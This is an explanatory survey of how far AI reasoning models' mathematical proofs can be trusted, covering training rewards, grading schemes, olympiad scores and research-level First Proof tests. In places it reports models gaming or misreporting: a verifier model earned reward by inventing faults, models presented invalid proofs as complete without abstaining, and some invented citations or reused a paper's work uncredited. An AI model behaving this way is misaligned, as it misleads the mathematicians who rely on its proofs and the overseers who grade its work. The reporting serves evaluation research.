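# Reliability of chain-of-thought reasoning in mathematical proofs: frontier AI systems compared

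## How reasoning models write proofs and what makes a proof valid

A reasoning model is a large language model that generates intermediate text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Given a mathematical problem, the model may use this text to restate the question, try several approaches, abandon those that fail and check intermediate results. It then writes its solution. If the problem asks for a proof, the solution is usually a natural-language proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose whose validity a reader must judge. A formal proof is instead written in a language that lets a computer check every step. AI researchers most often use Lean for this.

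A proof has to establish its conclusion, so a single invalid step can make it fail even when the conclusion is true. Language models write fluent mathematics whether or not the steps are valid, so the reliability of their proofs depends on what their training rewarded and on who or what checks the result.

### Reasoning, summary and finished proof

A model working on a proof can produce three texts: the private chain of thought, a summary of it for the user, and the finished proof. Users of the leading commercial systems do not see the private text. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation for Claude, that the text developers see is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and recent Claude models omit it unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning text but charges for it. It says this text runs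 from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

Both companies let developers influence that length. Extended thinking means letting a model generate a longer chain of thought before it answers, usually by setting an effort level or a token budget. OpenAI's effort levels run from "none" to "max", though GPT-6.2 Astra does not support "none". Anthropic's older models took a fixed token budget, while its newer ones adjust the amount of thinking to the problem, within the effort level the developer sets.

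People who check a proof normally work from the finished text alone. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts with olympiad experience grade model solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with the chains of thought removed. Journals likewise don't ask human authors for their scratch work. If a model checks a step in its chain of thought but leaves that check out of the proof, it doesn't help the reader. Whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it shows the considerations that led to the result, is a separate problem.

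### Valid proofs, gaps and errors

The mathematician David Hilbert gave the strictest definition of a proof about a century ago. As restated in Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B". The last statement is the theorem. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article with proofs strictly in this form.

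A natural-language proof is valid when every step follows from the hypotheses, established theorems or earlier steps, and a competent reader can fill in whatever the author left out. A gap is a step that may be true but that the text does not adequately justify. An error is a false statement or an invalid inference. How much an author may omit depends on the reader, so experts can disagree about whether a proof has a gap. They have less reason to disagree about an error once someone has pointed it out.

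### The minimum of x + 1/x

One short argument that the minimum of x + 1/x for x > 0 is 2 starts from the claim that the minimum occurs where the two terms are equal. Setting x = 1/x gives x = 1, where the value is 2.

The answer is right, but the argument is a bluff because its opening statement is unsupported and false as a general rule. For x + 4/x² with x > 0, the rule gives x³ = 4, so x is about 1.59 and the sum is about 3.17. But at x = 2 the sum is 3, which is the true minimum because x + 4/x² − 3 = (x − 2)²(x + 1)/x² is never negative for positive x.

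The bluff is easy to accept because it resembles a real theorem. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM) gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b, with equality exactly when a = b. For x + 1/x, the product of the terms is always 1, so the bound stays at 2 and the minimum is where the terms are equal. For x + 4/x², the product is 4/x, so the bound changes with x and the point where the terms are equal need not be the minimum. A proof for x + 1/x that cited AM-GM and noted the constant product would be valid. A charitable reader could therefore treat the bluff as a gap that one line would close, but as a general principle it is an error.

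Another valid proof needs only algebra:

x + 1/x − 2 = (x² − 2x + 1)/x = (x − 1)²/x

The square is never negative and x is positive, so x + 1/x is at least 2. At x = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the sum equals 2. The proof needs both parts, since the first shows only that the sum is never below 2.

In Lean, the statement of the theorem can look like this:

```lean
theorem min_of_sum :
    (∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → 2 ≤ x + 1 / x) ∧
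    (∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ x + 1 / x = 2)
```

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", and ℝ stands for the real numbers. The first line of the claim is the lower bound, and the second is that some x attains it. A proof would follow the symbol `:=`, and Lean would accept it only if every step obeyed its logical rules.

### Training on checkable answers

Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. Around 2022, researchers found that telling models "Let's think step by step" led them to write out intermediate steps and improved their answers. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-reward outputs more likely.

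The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model generated 16 responses. On mathematics problems, a program read the final answer from a fixed place in each response, such as a box, and compared it with the known answer. Training then made responses that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that put their reasoning between designated tags, which was the only constraint on the reasoning.

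The model's responses grew steadily longer during training without any instruction to write more, presumably because longer responses left room for checks and second attempts, and so more often ended in the right answer. The model rechecked its work and explored alternatives more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly rose. Its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

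DeepSeek had reason to prefer answers that a simple rule can check, because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that assigns its rewards, a problem known as reward hacking. But a rule that checks only the answer gives no credit for the steps. Suppose that 16 responses to the x + 1/x problem consist of six valid derivations, six bluffs that reach the right answer, and four wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. DeepSeek's method scores each response by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The valid derivations and the bluffs therefore each score about +0.58, while the wrong answers each score about −1.73.

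*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, calls the final answer an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a model can arrive at it "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". It reports that models rewarded for correct final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept invalid ones. Many theorems also have no final answer to check.

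*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that answer-only rewards still favor sound reasoning on average. Let α be the probability that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the same probability for an unsound chain, p the share of sound chains, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average credit is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound chains and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound ones, so training pushes toward soundness whenever α exceeds β. In the invented group above, α is 1 and β is 0.6, and the unsound chains average −0.35 even though the bluffs among them get positive credit.

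The argument is correct, but how strongly training pushes toward correct reasoning depends on the difference between α and β. If every training problem were a sum of two terms with a constant product, the bluff would succeed every time and training would never discourage it. Wen and colleagues also support the argument with an experiment that compared a model before and after such training. They counted an attempt only when both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and the trained version did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A small language model judged the reasoning, and they confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

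A model can give the right answer to an inequality problem without a valid argument for it. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turned olympiad-level inequalities into questions with a checkable answer, such as finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. Each solution was scored first on the answer alone and then on the steps as well, with language models as judges. xAI's Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the 200 test problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed both checks. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. The most common faults were logical gaps, followed by generalization from toy cases, such as declaring an inequality true for all numbers because it holds for 1, 2 and 3. These were models of early 2025, and a single objection from any judge failed a solution, so the low figures are weak evidence about current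 systems. The drop still shows how much a score can depend on whether graders check the steps.

Some right answers may come from memory. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls jumps to the correct result that bypass the reasoning "Miracle Steps" and links them to recall of the answer, though the evidence is correlational. Answer-based training can also lead to odd habits in proofs. Petrov and colleagues saw models box a final answer in problems that didn't require one. QwQ, for example, correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfied a problem's conditions, then boxed only the number 2.

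Developers have since begun to reward the argument itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls schemes that score intermediate steps process rewards. Shao and colleagues instead score the whole proof. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs, the team trained a verifier model to predict the grades, and the verifier's score became the reward for a model that writes proofs. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing faults, so the team trained another model to check that the faults were real. Rewarding prose arguments thus brings back a neural network as the judge, which DeepSeek had avoided in its earlier work. *VeriLogic* (2026), which trains models on logical deduction problems, scores the submitted proof separately from the final answer, and a rejected proof earns no verification reward even if the answer is right.

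### Ways of grading a proof

Final-answer grading compares the number or expression at the end of a solution with a known answer. It takes little effort, and most of its practical difficulties involve format, such as recognizing that 1/√2 and √2/2 are equal. Because it doesn't check the reasoning, it gives the bluff about x + 1/x full marks.

Rubric grading awards points for parts of an argument. Petrov and colleagues used the olympiad convention of seven points per problem and had two judges grade independently. For one problem about the digits of large powers, they gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for the transformation that makes the formula tractable, two for the bound and one for finishing the proof. Shao and colleagues use a coarser scale, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or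 critical gaps. On a seven-point rubric, the bluff might earn a point for finding x = 1. Rubrics work best when graders already know how a solution should go, because they have to improvise when a proof takes an unexpected approach.

Research problems call for journal-style refereeing. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave each anonymized AI solution to two or three specialists, who chose among four verdicts:

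- essentially flawless, where any disagreement is about style;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that an author can readily correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to address;
- reject, for a strategy that is not clearly salvageable.

Editors then settled on one verdict per solution. If a solution had a mathematical error or gap, they told referees to call the revisions minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem without reviewing the correction, and major otherwise. By this test, the bluff about x + 1/x might need only minor revisions, since any mathematician could supply the missing line. An added line would not help with x + 4/x², because the stated minimum is wrong.

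Computer checking gives no partial credit. In Lean, "the minimum occurs where the two terms are equal" would have to be stated precisely and proved, and the general version has no proof. Petrov and colleagues object that this can be too harsh on mostly correct reasoning, since a minor slip is enough to make an otherwise valid proof fail.

### Measures of success

Pass@1 is the probability that a single response is correct. Evaluators usually estimate it by averaging over several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and it can be much higher. If attempts at a problem were independent and each succeeded with probability p, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 20% success rate would become 83% with eight attempts. Real attempts vary less than this formula assumes. Petrov and colleagues found that models often repeated the same wrong strategy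 in all four attempts.

A high pass@k helps a user only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. Shao and colleagues therefore also report Best@32, the score of the proof that the model rated highest among its 32 candidates. When the grader reads only final answers, more attempts also give the model more chances to reach the correct answer by luck. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the chain of thought and the answer are both correct.

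The share of claimed proofs that are wrong is a better measure than pass@1 or pass@k of how far to trust a proof that a model presents as finished. It is the number of false-proof claims, in which a model presents an invalid proof as valid, divided by the number of responses that claim a proof. Abstentions, in which the model reports that it found no proof, count in neither number. For example, one system might claim proofs for all of 100 problems and be right on 60, while another claims 50, is right on 48 and abstains on the rest. The first has the better pass@1, 60% against 48%, but 40% of its claimed proofs are wrong, against 4% for the second. A mathematician who has to check each proof by hand may well prefer the second. The models that Petrov and colleagues tested in 2025 almost never abstained. The notable exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3 at a single problem.

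## Competition proofs graded by experts, from 2025 to 2026

### The USA olympiad of March 2025

In the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), high-school students have two days to write full proofs for six problems. Students qualify through answer-only contests such as the AIME, on which reasoning models did about as well as top students by early 2025. Petrov and colleagues used that year's olympiad to test whether the models could also write proofs, and they ran the first models within hours of the problems' release.

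Each model attempted every problem four times. The four judges had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They practiced on three problems from the 2024 contest. The USAMO publishes no official solutions, so the team found solutions on olympiad forums, checked them, and used them to build its grading schemes.

Seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 points or fewer out of 42 (under 5%). Only one of their 168 solutions, Grok 3's attempt at Problem 1, earned full marks. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 points, and its attempts cost $228. Of the other four models, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points (30%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3 (25%), OpenAI's o3 9.1 (22%), and OpenAI's o4-mini 8.0 (19%). Nearly all of these four models' points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

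The four higher scores are less certain than the low ones. The team tested those models after the initial grading, so the judges graded proofs that were not fully anonymized. Models released after the contest could also have been trained on the problems. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems were public. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports a best score of just under 5% among models released before the contest, so it does not count Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of them.

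The judges also recorded where each solution first went wrong. The most common errors were logical, such as a step that did not follow or a misreading of what the model had already shown. Other solutions relied on an unproved or false assumption, or followed a strategy that could not work. Most models calculated well, though the original DeepSeek-R1 made more algebra and arithmetic errors than the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro often invented citations. By contrast, according to Petrov and colleagues, students who fail usually know that they have not found a solution.

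### Public and unreleased models at the 2025 International Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of them with the help of formal languages, scoring 28 points and reaching the silver-medal standard (Google DeepMind, 2025). In July 2025, unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems in ordinary mathematical prose, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

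Different people graded Google's and OpenAI's results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. OpenAI ran its own test, and three outside IMO medalists graded the solutions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one of the contest's graders wrote that no formal agreement governed AI participation. The grader also worried about transparency, because the IMO publishes every student's mark, even a zero.

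Publicly available models did much worse. The best of them scored below 40% on the same problems in *MathArena* (2025), the first paper on a platform that tests models on newly released competitions, and much of that score was partial credit. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an essay by a mathematician, noted that none of the models in MathArena's test (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1) had produced a completely correct solution. Yet across all the competitions on the platform, most of which graded only final answers, the leading models beat 99% of human participants.

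The unreleased models may have been better at proofs, but they may also have had more attempts. According to the essay, models in such contests often write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest, whereas a student writes only one.

Epoch AI, a research group, compared public models' results on the AIME, USAMO and IMO by problem difficulty. On problems rated up to 5 on its scale, the best public models were right more than 95% of the time. On those rated 6 or 7, GPT-5 scored above 67%, and Epoch AI attributed the remaining gap to reliability. The scale mixes AIME answers with olympiad proofs, so the figures for easier problems are weak evidence of proof-writing ability.

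### Official graders at two university contests

In late 2025, the MathArena team persuaded the organizers of two university contests to grade AI proofs. One was the Putnam, an undergraduate competition with 12 problems worth ten points each. Its organizers accepted six sets of AI solutions. The MathArena team corrected formatting where necessary but did not change the mathematics.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored highest, with 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. It ran inside the harness from the DeepSeekMath-V2 project, which is software that calls a model many times to search, check and revise. The score is therefore for the model and harness together, and may be a poor guide to how the model would do in a single attempt. Putnam graders mark every student's work once and then reexamine the best papers. They saw the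 AI solutions only in this second round, and used the same rubrics as for the students. They knew that AI had written these solutions, but not which model wrote each one.

The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students, graded AI proofs under stricter conditions. The organizers accepted one set of solutions from a model and did not tell the jury where it came from. Human contestants also submit their work as PDF files, so the AI submission did not stand out. This protected the marks from prejudice for or against AI, which the Putnam procedure could not do.

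### The USA olympiad of 2026

A year after most models had failed to reach 5% on the USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the new edition and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 98.2%. GPT-5.5 lost less than one point of the 42 on average. Other models were far behind, as the results from Dekoninck and colleagues show:

| Model | USAMO 2026 proofs | Final-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 92.3% |
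| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 66.1% |

The two columns use different problems, and the team chose some of the final-answer problems because earlier models had failed them. The difference between a model's two scores therefore does not measure how many of its right answers rest on bad arguments. But the models that were better at finding answers were not always better at writing proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on answers and about 21 percentage points worse on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth of the seven on answers and sixth on proofs.

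Human graders had a smaller role in these scores than in the 2025 scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from reference solutions, and the team heavily revised most of the drafts because some excluded even minor variations on valid approaches. Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard format. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each proof as a jury, so each graded its own proofs as well as other models' proofs. If their scores differed widely, they read each other's evaluations and scored again. The lowest score counted, because model judges tend to be generous.

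Finally, the team reviewed every solution manually, with the jury's explanations available. For the three models that were also part of the jury, this review changed the total by less than one percentage point.

The review was weakest on the two geometry problems, which make up a third of the contest. Many models had turned these problems into pages of algebra, which are slow to check. The reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant fault in these proofs and concentrated on penalizing the faults consistently. If all three jurors missed an algebraic error, the proof could therefore have kept marks it should have lost.

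According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the proofs differed mainly in how well they were explained. Their judges found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with separate claims and lemmas where these helped. GLM 5, an open model, often wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. Qwen3.5-397B, another open model, often wrote too little and left out important details. This can be the more serious problem, since a missing detail may be a gap in the proof.

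### Perfect scores at the 2026 International Olympiad

The next IMO took place in Shanghai in July 2026. Seven of the 666 contestants earned all 42 points, and a gold medal required at least 29 points. Several AI systems also scored 42, though the evidence behind their scores varies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model wrote four proofs for each problem without tools or a harness. Anthropic set effort to the maximum and capped output at 256,000 tokens. One solution hit the cap, and Anthropic replaced it with a new attempt at lower effort. Three model judges, two of them Anthropic's own, graded the proofs against rubrics that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A proof passed only if all three judges accepted it, and all 24 proofs passed.

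Human experts then graded one proof per problem and gave all six full marks. Anthropic had chosen which proofs to send them in advance, so it could not pick the best of the four for each problem. The model judges approved the other 18 proofs, but the experts did not grade them.

The Chinese social media company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, announced a perfect score at the IMO for its model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, described the model as the lightest in its family. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, RedNote said that the IMO's organizers had graded the solutions. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit within a time limit without human help. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia.

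Other results came from outside the AI developers. The Standard also reported a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math and to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and said that all four scored 42. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, a blog post from a company that makes a coding agent, reports a score of 35 for Kimi K3. Cline used a model as the grader and reported each system's best score over several attempts. Its other scores include 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 for Claude Fable 5 and 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose solutions cost about 12 cents. Different attempts or a stricter grader could explain the seven-point difference for Kimi K3. Neither test used the IMO's own graders, so these scores are weaker evidence than the results that experts checked.

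### Why MathArena retired the contests

MathArena has since retired the USAMO, the Putnam and its other proof contests, along with the AIME. GPT-5.5 had reached 98% on the USAMO and 97% on the AIME, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Dekoninck and colleagues turned instead to questions drawn from new research papers.

They also consider the proof contests too small to compare models reliably. One USAMO problem is worth a sixth of the total score. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues' significance test separated most of the weak models from the top four but could not rank the models within either group.

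The same problem limits what anyone can conclude from a perfect score. A system that can prove 80% of IMO-level problems, with independent success on each, would still solve all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Further attempts at the same six problems help less than new problems would, because a model that can solve a problem once can often solve it again. Opus 5's 24 accepted proofs are therefore good evidence that it could solve these six problems consistently, but weaker evidence about its success rate on the next six.

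Perfect scores show that models can write complete proofs for difficult new problems, which almost none could do in early 2025. But olympiad problems are limited to school-level algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The people who set them already know that a solution exists, and graders can compare a proof with reference solutions, whereas a mathematician who asks a model about an open question has neither advantage.

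A perfect score also contains no failures, so it cannot show whether a model would admit it had no proof or present an invalid one when a problem is too hard. In other tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

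## Research-level proofs judged by expert referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on questions that arose in its contributors' own research. The contributors have proved their results but not published the proofs, so models cannot have learned them in training, but specialists can still judge whether an AI's proof is valid. The project released batches of ten problems in February, June and October 2026. The organizers ran the tests on the second and third batches themselves and had experts grade every solution, so these batches are the best available evidence on how often AI systems' research-level proofs are correct.

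### The informal first batch

In February, the organizers published ten problems, gave anyone a week to try them, and then released the solutions. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, but the organizers did not enforce this or grade the attempts. They had also tried the problems on public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to the news site The Sociable, these models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

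OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It had initially thought the same of its proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff also contributed to the result. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy or asked it to expand a proof after an expert commented, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

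### Ten problems and thirty referees in June

Abouzaid and colleagues designed the second batch to rule out such help. They asked mathematicians for problems that required a nonstandard idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. An independent expert checked each human proof. The contributors then tried their problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using a service that retained no data. The organizers dropped two problems because the answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten that remained, so the batch was probably harder for AI than an unscreened set.

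Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human input. The organizers ran the systems on cloud machines that they controlled. Four systems took part:

- ProofCouncil, a harness by a team mainly from ETH Zurich, which relied mostly on GPT-5.5 Pro;
- the UCLA Moonshot Harness, which also used GPT-5.5 Pro;
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness, which received one prompt per problem;
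- Momus, a harness from Princeton that used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty referees, three per problem, graded the solutions. They saw the systems only under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. A solution passed if the editors' final verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions". Bad writing or missing citations could not lower the grade of a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions". Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

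Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, five of them as essentially flawless. The editors asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions passed. It submitted none for the tenth problem because of repeated server errors in OpenAI's API, through which the harness called the model. The organizers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that one too, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did, and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore credited the best system with "six or seven" problems.

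The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, and Momus passed one. Momus's developers found signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its score is weak evidence about that model.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing proof. The time contributors had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether any system would pass. Two mathematicians had worked for four or five months on a problem in lattice theory, and both the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth of MIT had spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on a problem in metric geometry, and all four systems failed to solve it.

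Similar results in the literature helped the systems solve some problems. Three systems solved a problem related to paper Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. But ProofCouncil also found a new proof for a problem about a random differential equation. This proof established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

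The referees rarely disagreed about whether a solution should pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists individual recommendations showing that, for 38 of the 39 solutions, every referee was on the same side of the line between minor and major revisions. The exception was a UCLA solution for which two referees recommended minor revisions and one recommended major revisions. The referees met in person and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so their judgments were not entirely independent. Even so, the scores probably depended little on which referees read which solutions.

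At least five of the 22 failed solutions were presented as incomplete: three from Momus, one from ProofCouncil and one from the UCLA harness. The editors' summaries don't mention ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presenting any of its ten solutions this way, so it apparently presented all ten as complete proofs, and five of them failed. The prompt OpenAI supplied may have contributed, because it told the model not to return "until a complete proof is achieved".

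### Negative scoring in October

In the third batch, a wrong proof could score lower than a missing one, which was not the case in June. Referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, and a missing solution counted as 0. If a valid proof earned 1 and an invalid one −1, a system with probability p of being right could expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from submitting. That is positive only when p is above one half, so a system would do better on average to leave out a proof more likely to be wrong than right. Referees could also give scores in between, which would shift this threshold.

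First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems: an updated ProofCouncil, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own, Anthropic's harness Siege, and two other harnesses, MerLean and Humanize. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The contributors' proofs could now run to 12 pages. As before, each system had 24 hours and one attempt, and thirty experts graded anonymized solutions.

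A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. The table gives the results of both batches, with the June passes counted from the editors' decisions.

| Batch | System | Main models | Solutions submitted | Passed or correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
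| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 10 | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil and the underlying OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. The two extra for ProofCouncil appear to include the problem it lost to the API failure, since the editors had passed only six of its solutions. The newer models are probably better at proofs, but the problems and the pass rule also changed between the batches.

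ProofCouncil failed only one problem, on geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra solved without a harness. ProofCouncil solved all three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed on its own. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model did alone, so a harness can do worse than the model it calls.

Siege was the only system that did not submit a proof for every problem. It ranks below MerLean in the table because it had only three correct solutions, but it submitted just five proofs, while MerLean got four of ten right. Even on the problems it chose, Siege was no more accurate than GPT-6 Astra was on the full set, where seven of ten proofs were correct. Siege may also have been at a disadvantage because it ran without web search, which Jiang and colleagues note was on only for ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean.

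Every solution from Humanize contained major errors, and the reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Yet Kimi K3 had scored 35 or 42 points out of 42 in the unofficial tests on the 2026 International Olympiad. First Proof tested Kimi K3 only within the Humanize harness, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a high olympiad score evidently does not guarantee valid research proofs. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to learn how they fail.

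### Exposition and attribution

A correct proof can still be hard to check or fail to credit the work it depends on. In June, the referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and six of ProofCouncil's nine. Some solutions to the Möbius band problem reused Schwartz's terminology and even his diagram labels without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission.

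The October referees scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, but in seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof considers this a substantial improvement, but the writing remained weak. Even for ProofCouncil, a third of the solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

Both marks help a reader judge how far to trust a proof. A citation often replaces the proof of a step, so the step is unsupported if the cited paper doesn't contain the result. Poor writing makes errors harder to find. One referee in the June test accepted the UCLA harness's proof in lattice theory but found its unmotivated, interleaved arguments "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, told the news service of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding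 of the test was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### The limits of ten problems

Even if the ten problems were a random sample from one large collection, a score of 7 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the true success rate. The interval would be about 56% to nearly 100% for a score of 9, and 0% to 31% for a score of 0.

Two systems that attempt the same problems can be compared more directly, but ten problems are still too few to separate close competitors. In October, ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra had different results on four problems, and ProofCouncil did better on three of them. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5% of the time, so the data cannot establish that ProofCouncil is better. But Astra solved seven problems that Humanize did not, and Humanize solved none that Astra missed, which is too large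 a gap to attribute to chance.

Each problem had a fairly short proof that a human had already found. The organizers also chose the problems for a balance of fields and difficulty, and in June they excluded problems that earlier models could solve. The scores therefore describe performance on well-posed problems with known solutions, not on open questions or a random sample of research mathematics.

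### Final answers from recent papers

Tests that require only a final answer can cover many more problems. ArXivMath, one of the benchmarks that replaced competitions at MathArena, draws its questions from new research papers. Each month, a language model screens abstracts, writes a question from each suitable paper and checks it against the source. A human reviewer then corrects or rejects it. One August question concerns nonzero harmonic functions on the unit ball in three dimensions. The answer is a single number that describes how large the part of the boundary can be where such a function and its gradient both vanish.

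Since August, Dekoninck and colleagues have favored questions that were open until the source paper answered them, and 25 of that month's 57 questions were of this kind. Models may run programs on a local computer but have no internet access. A model judge compares their final answers with the reference answer, which is much easier than checking a research proof. When the team tested the judge on earlier editions, it graded 99.65% of responses correctly.

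The results for a representative set of models were:

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

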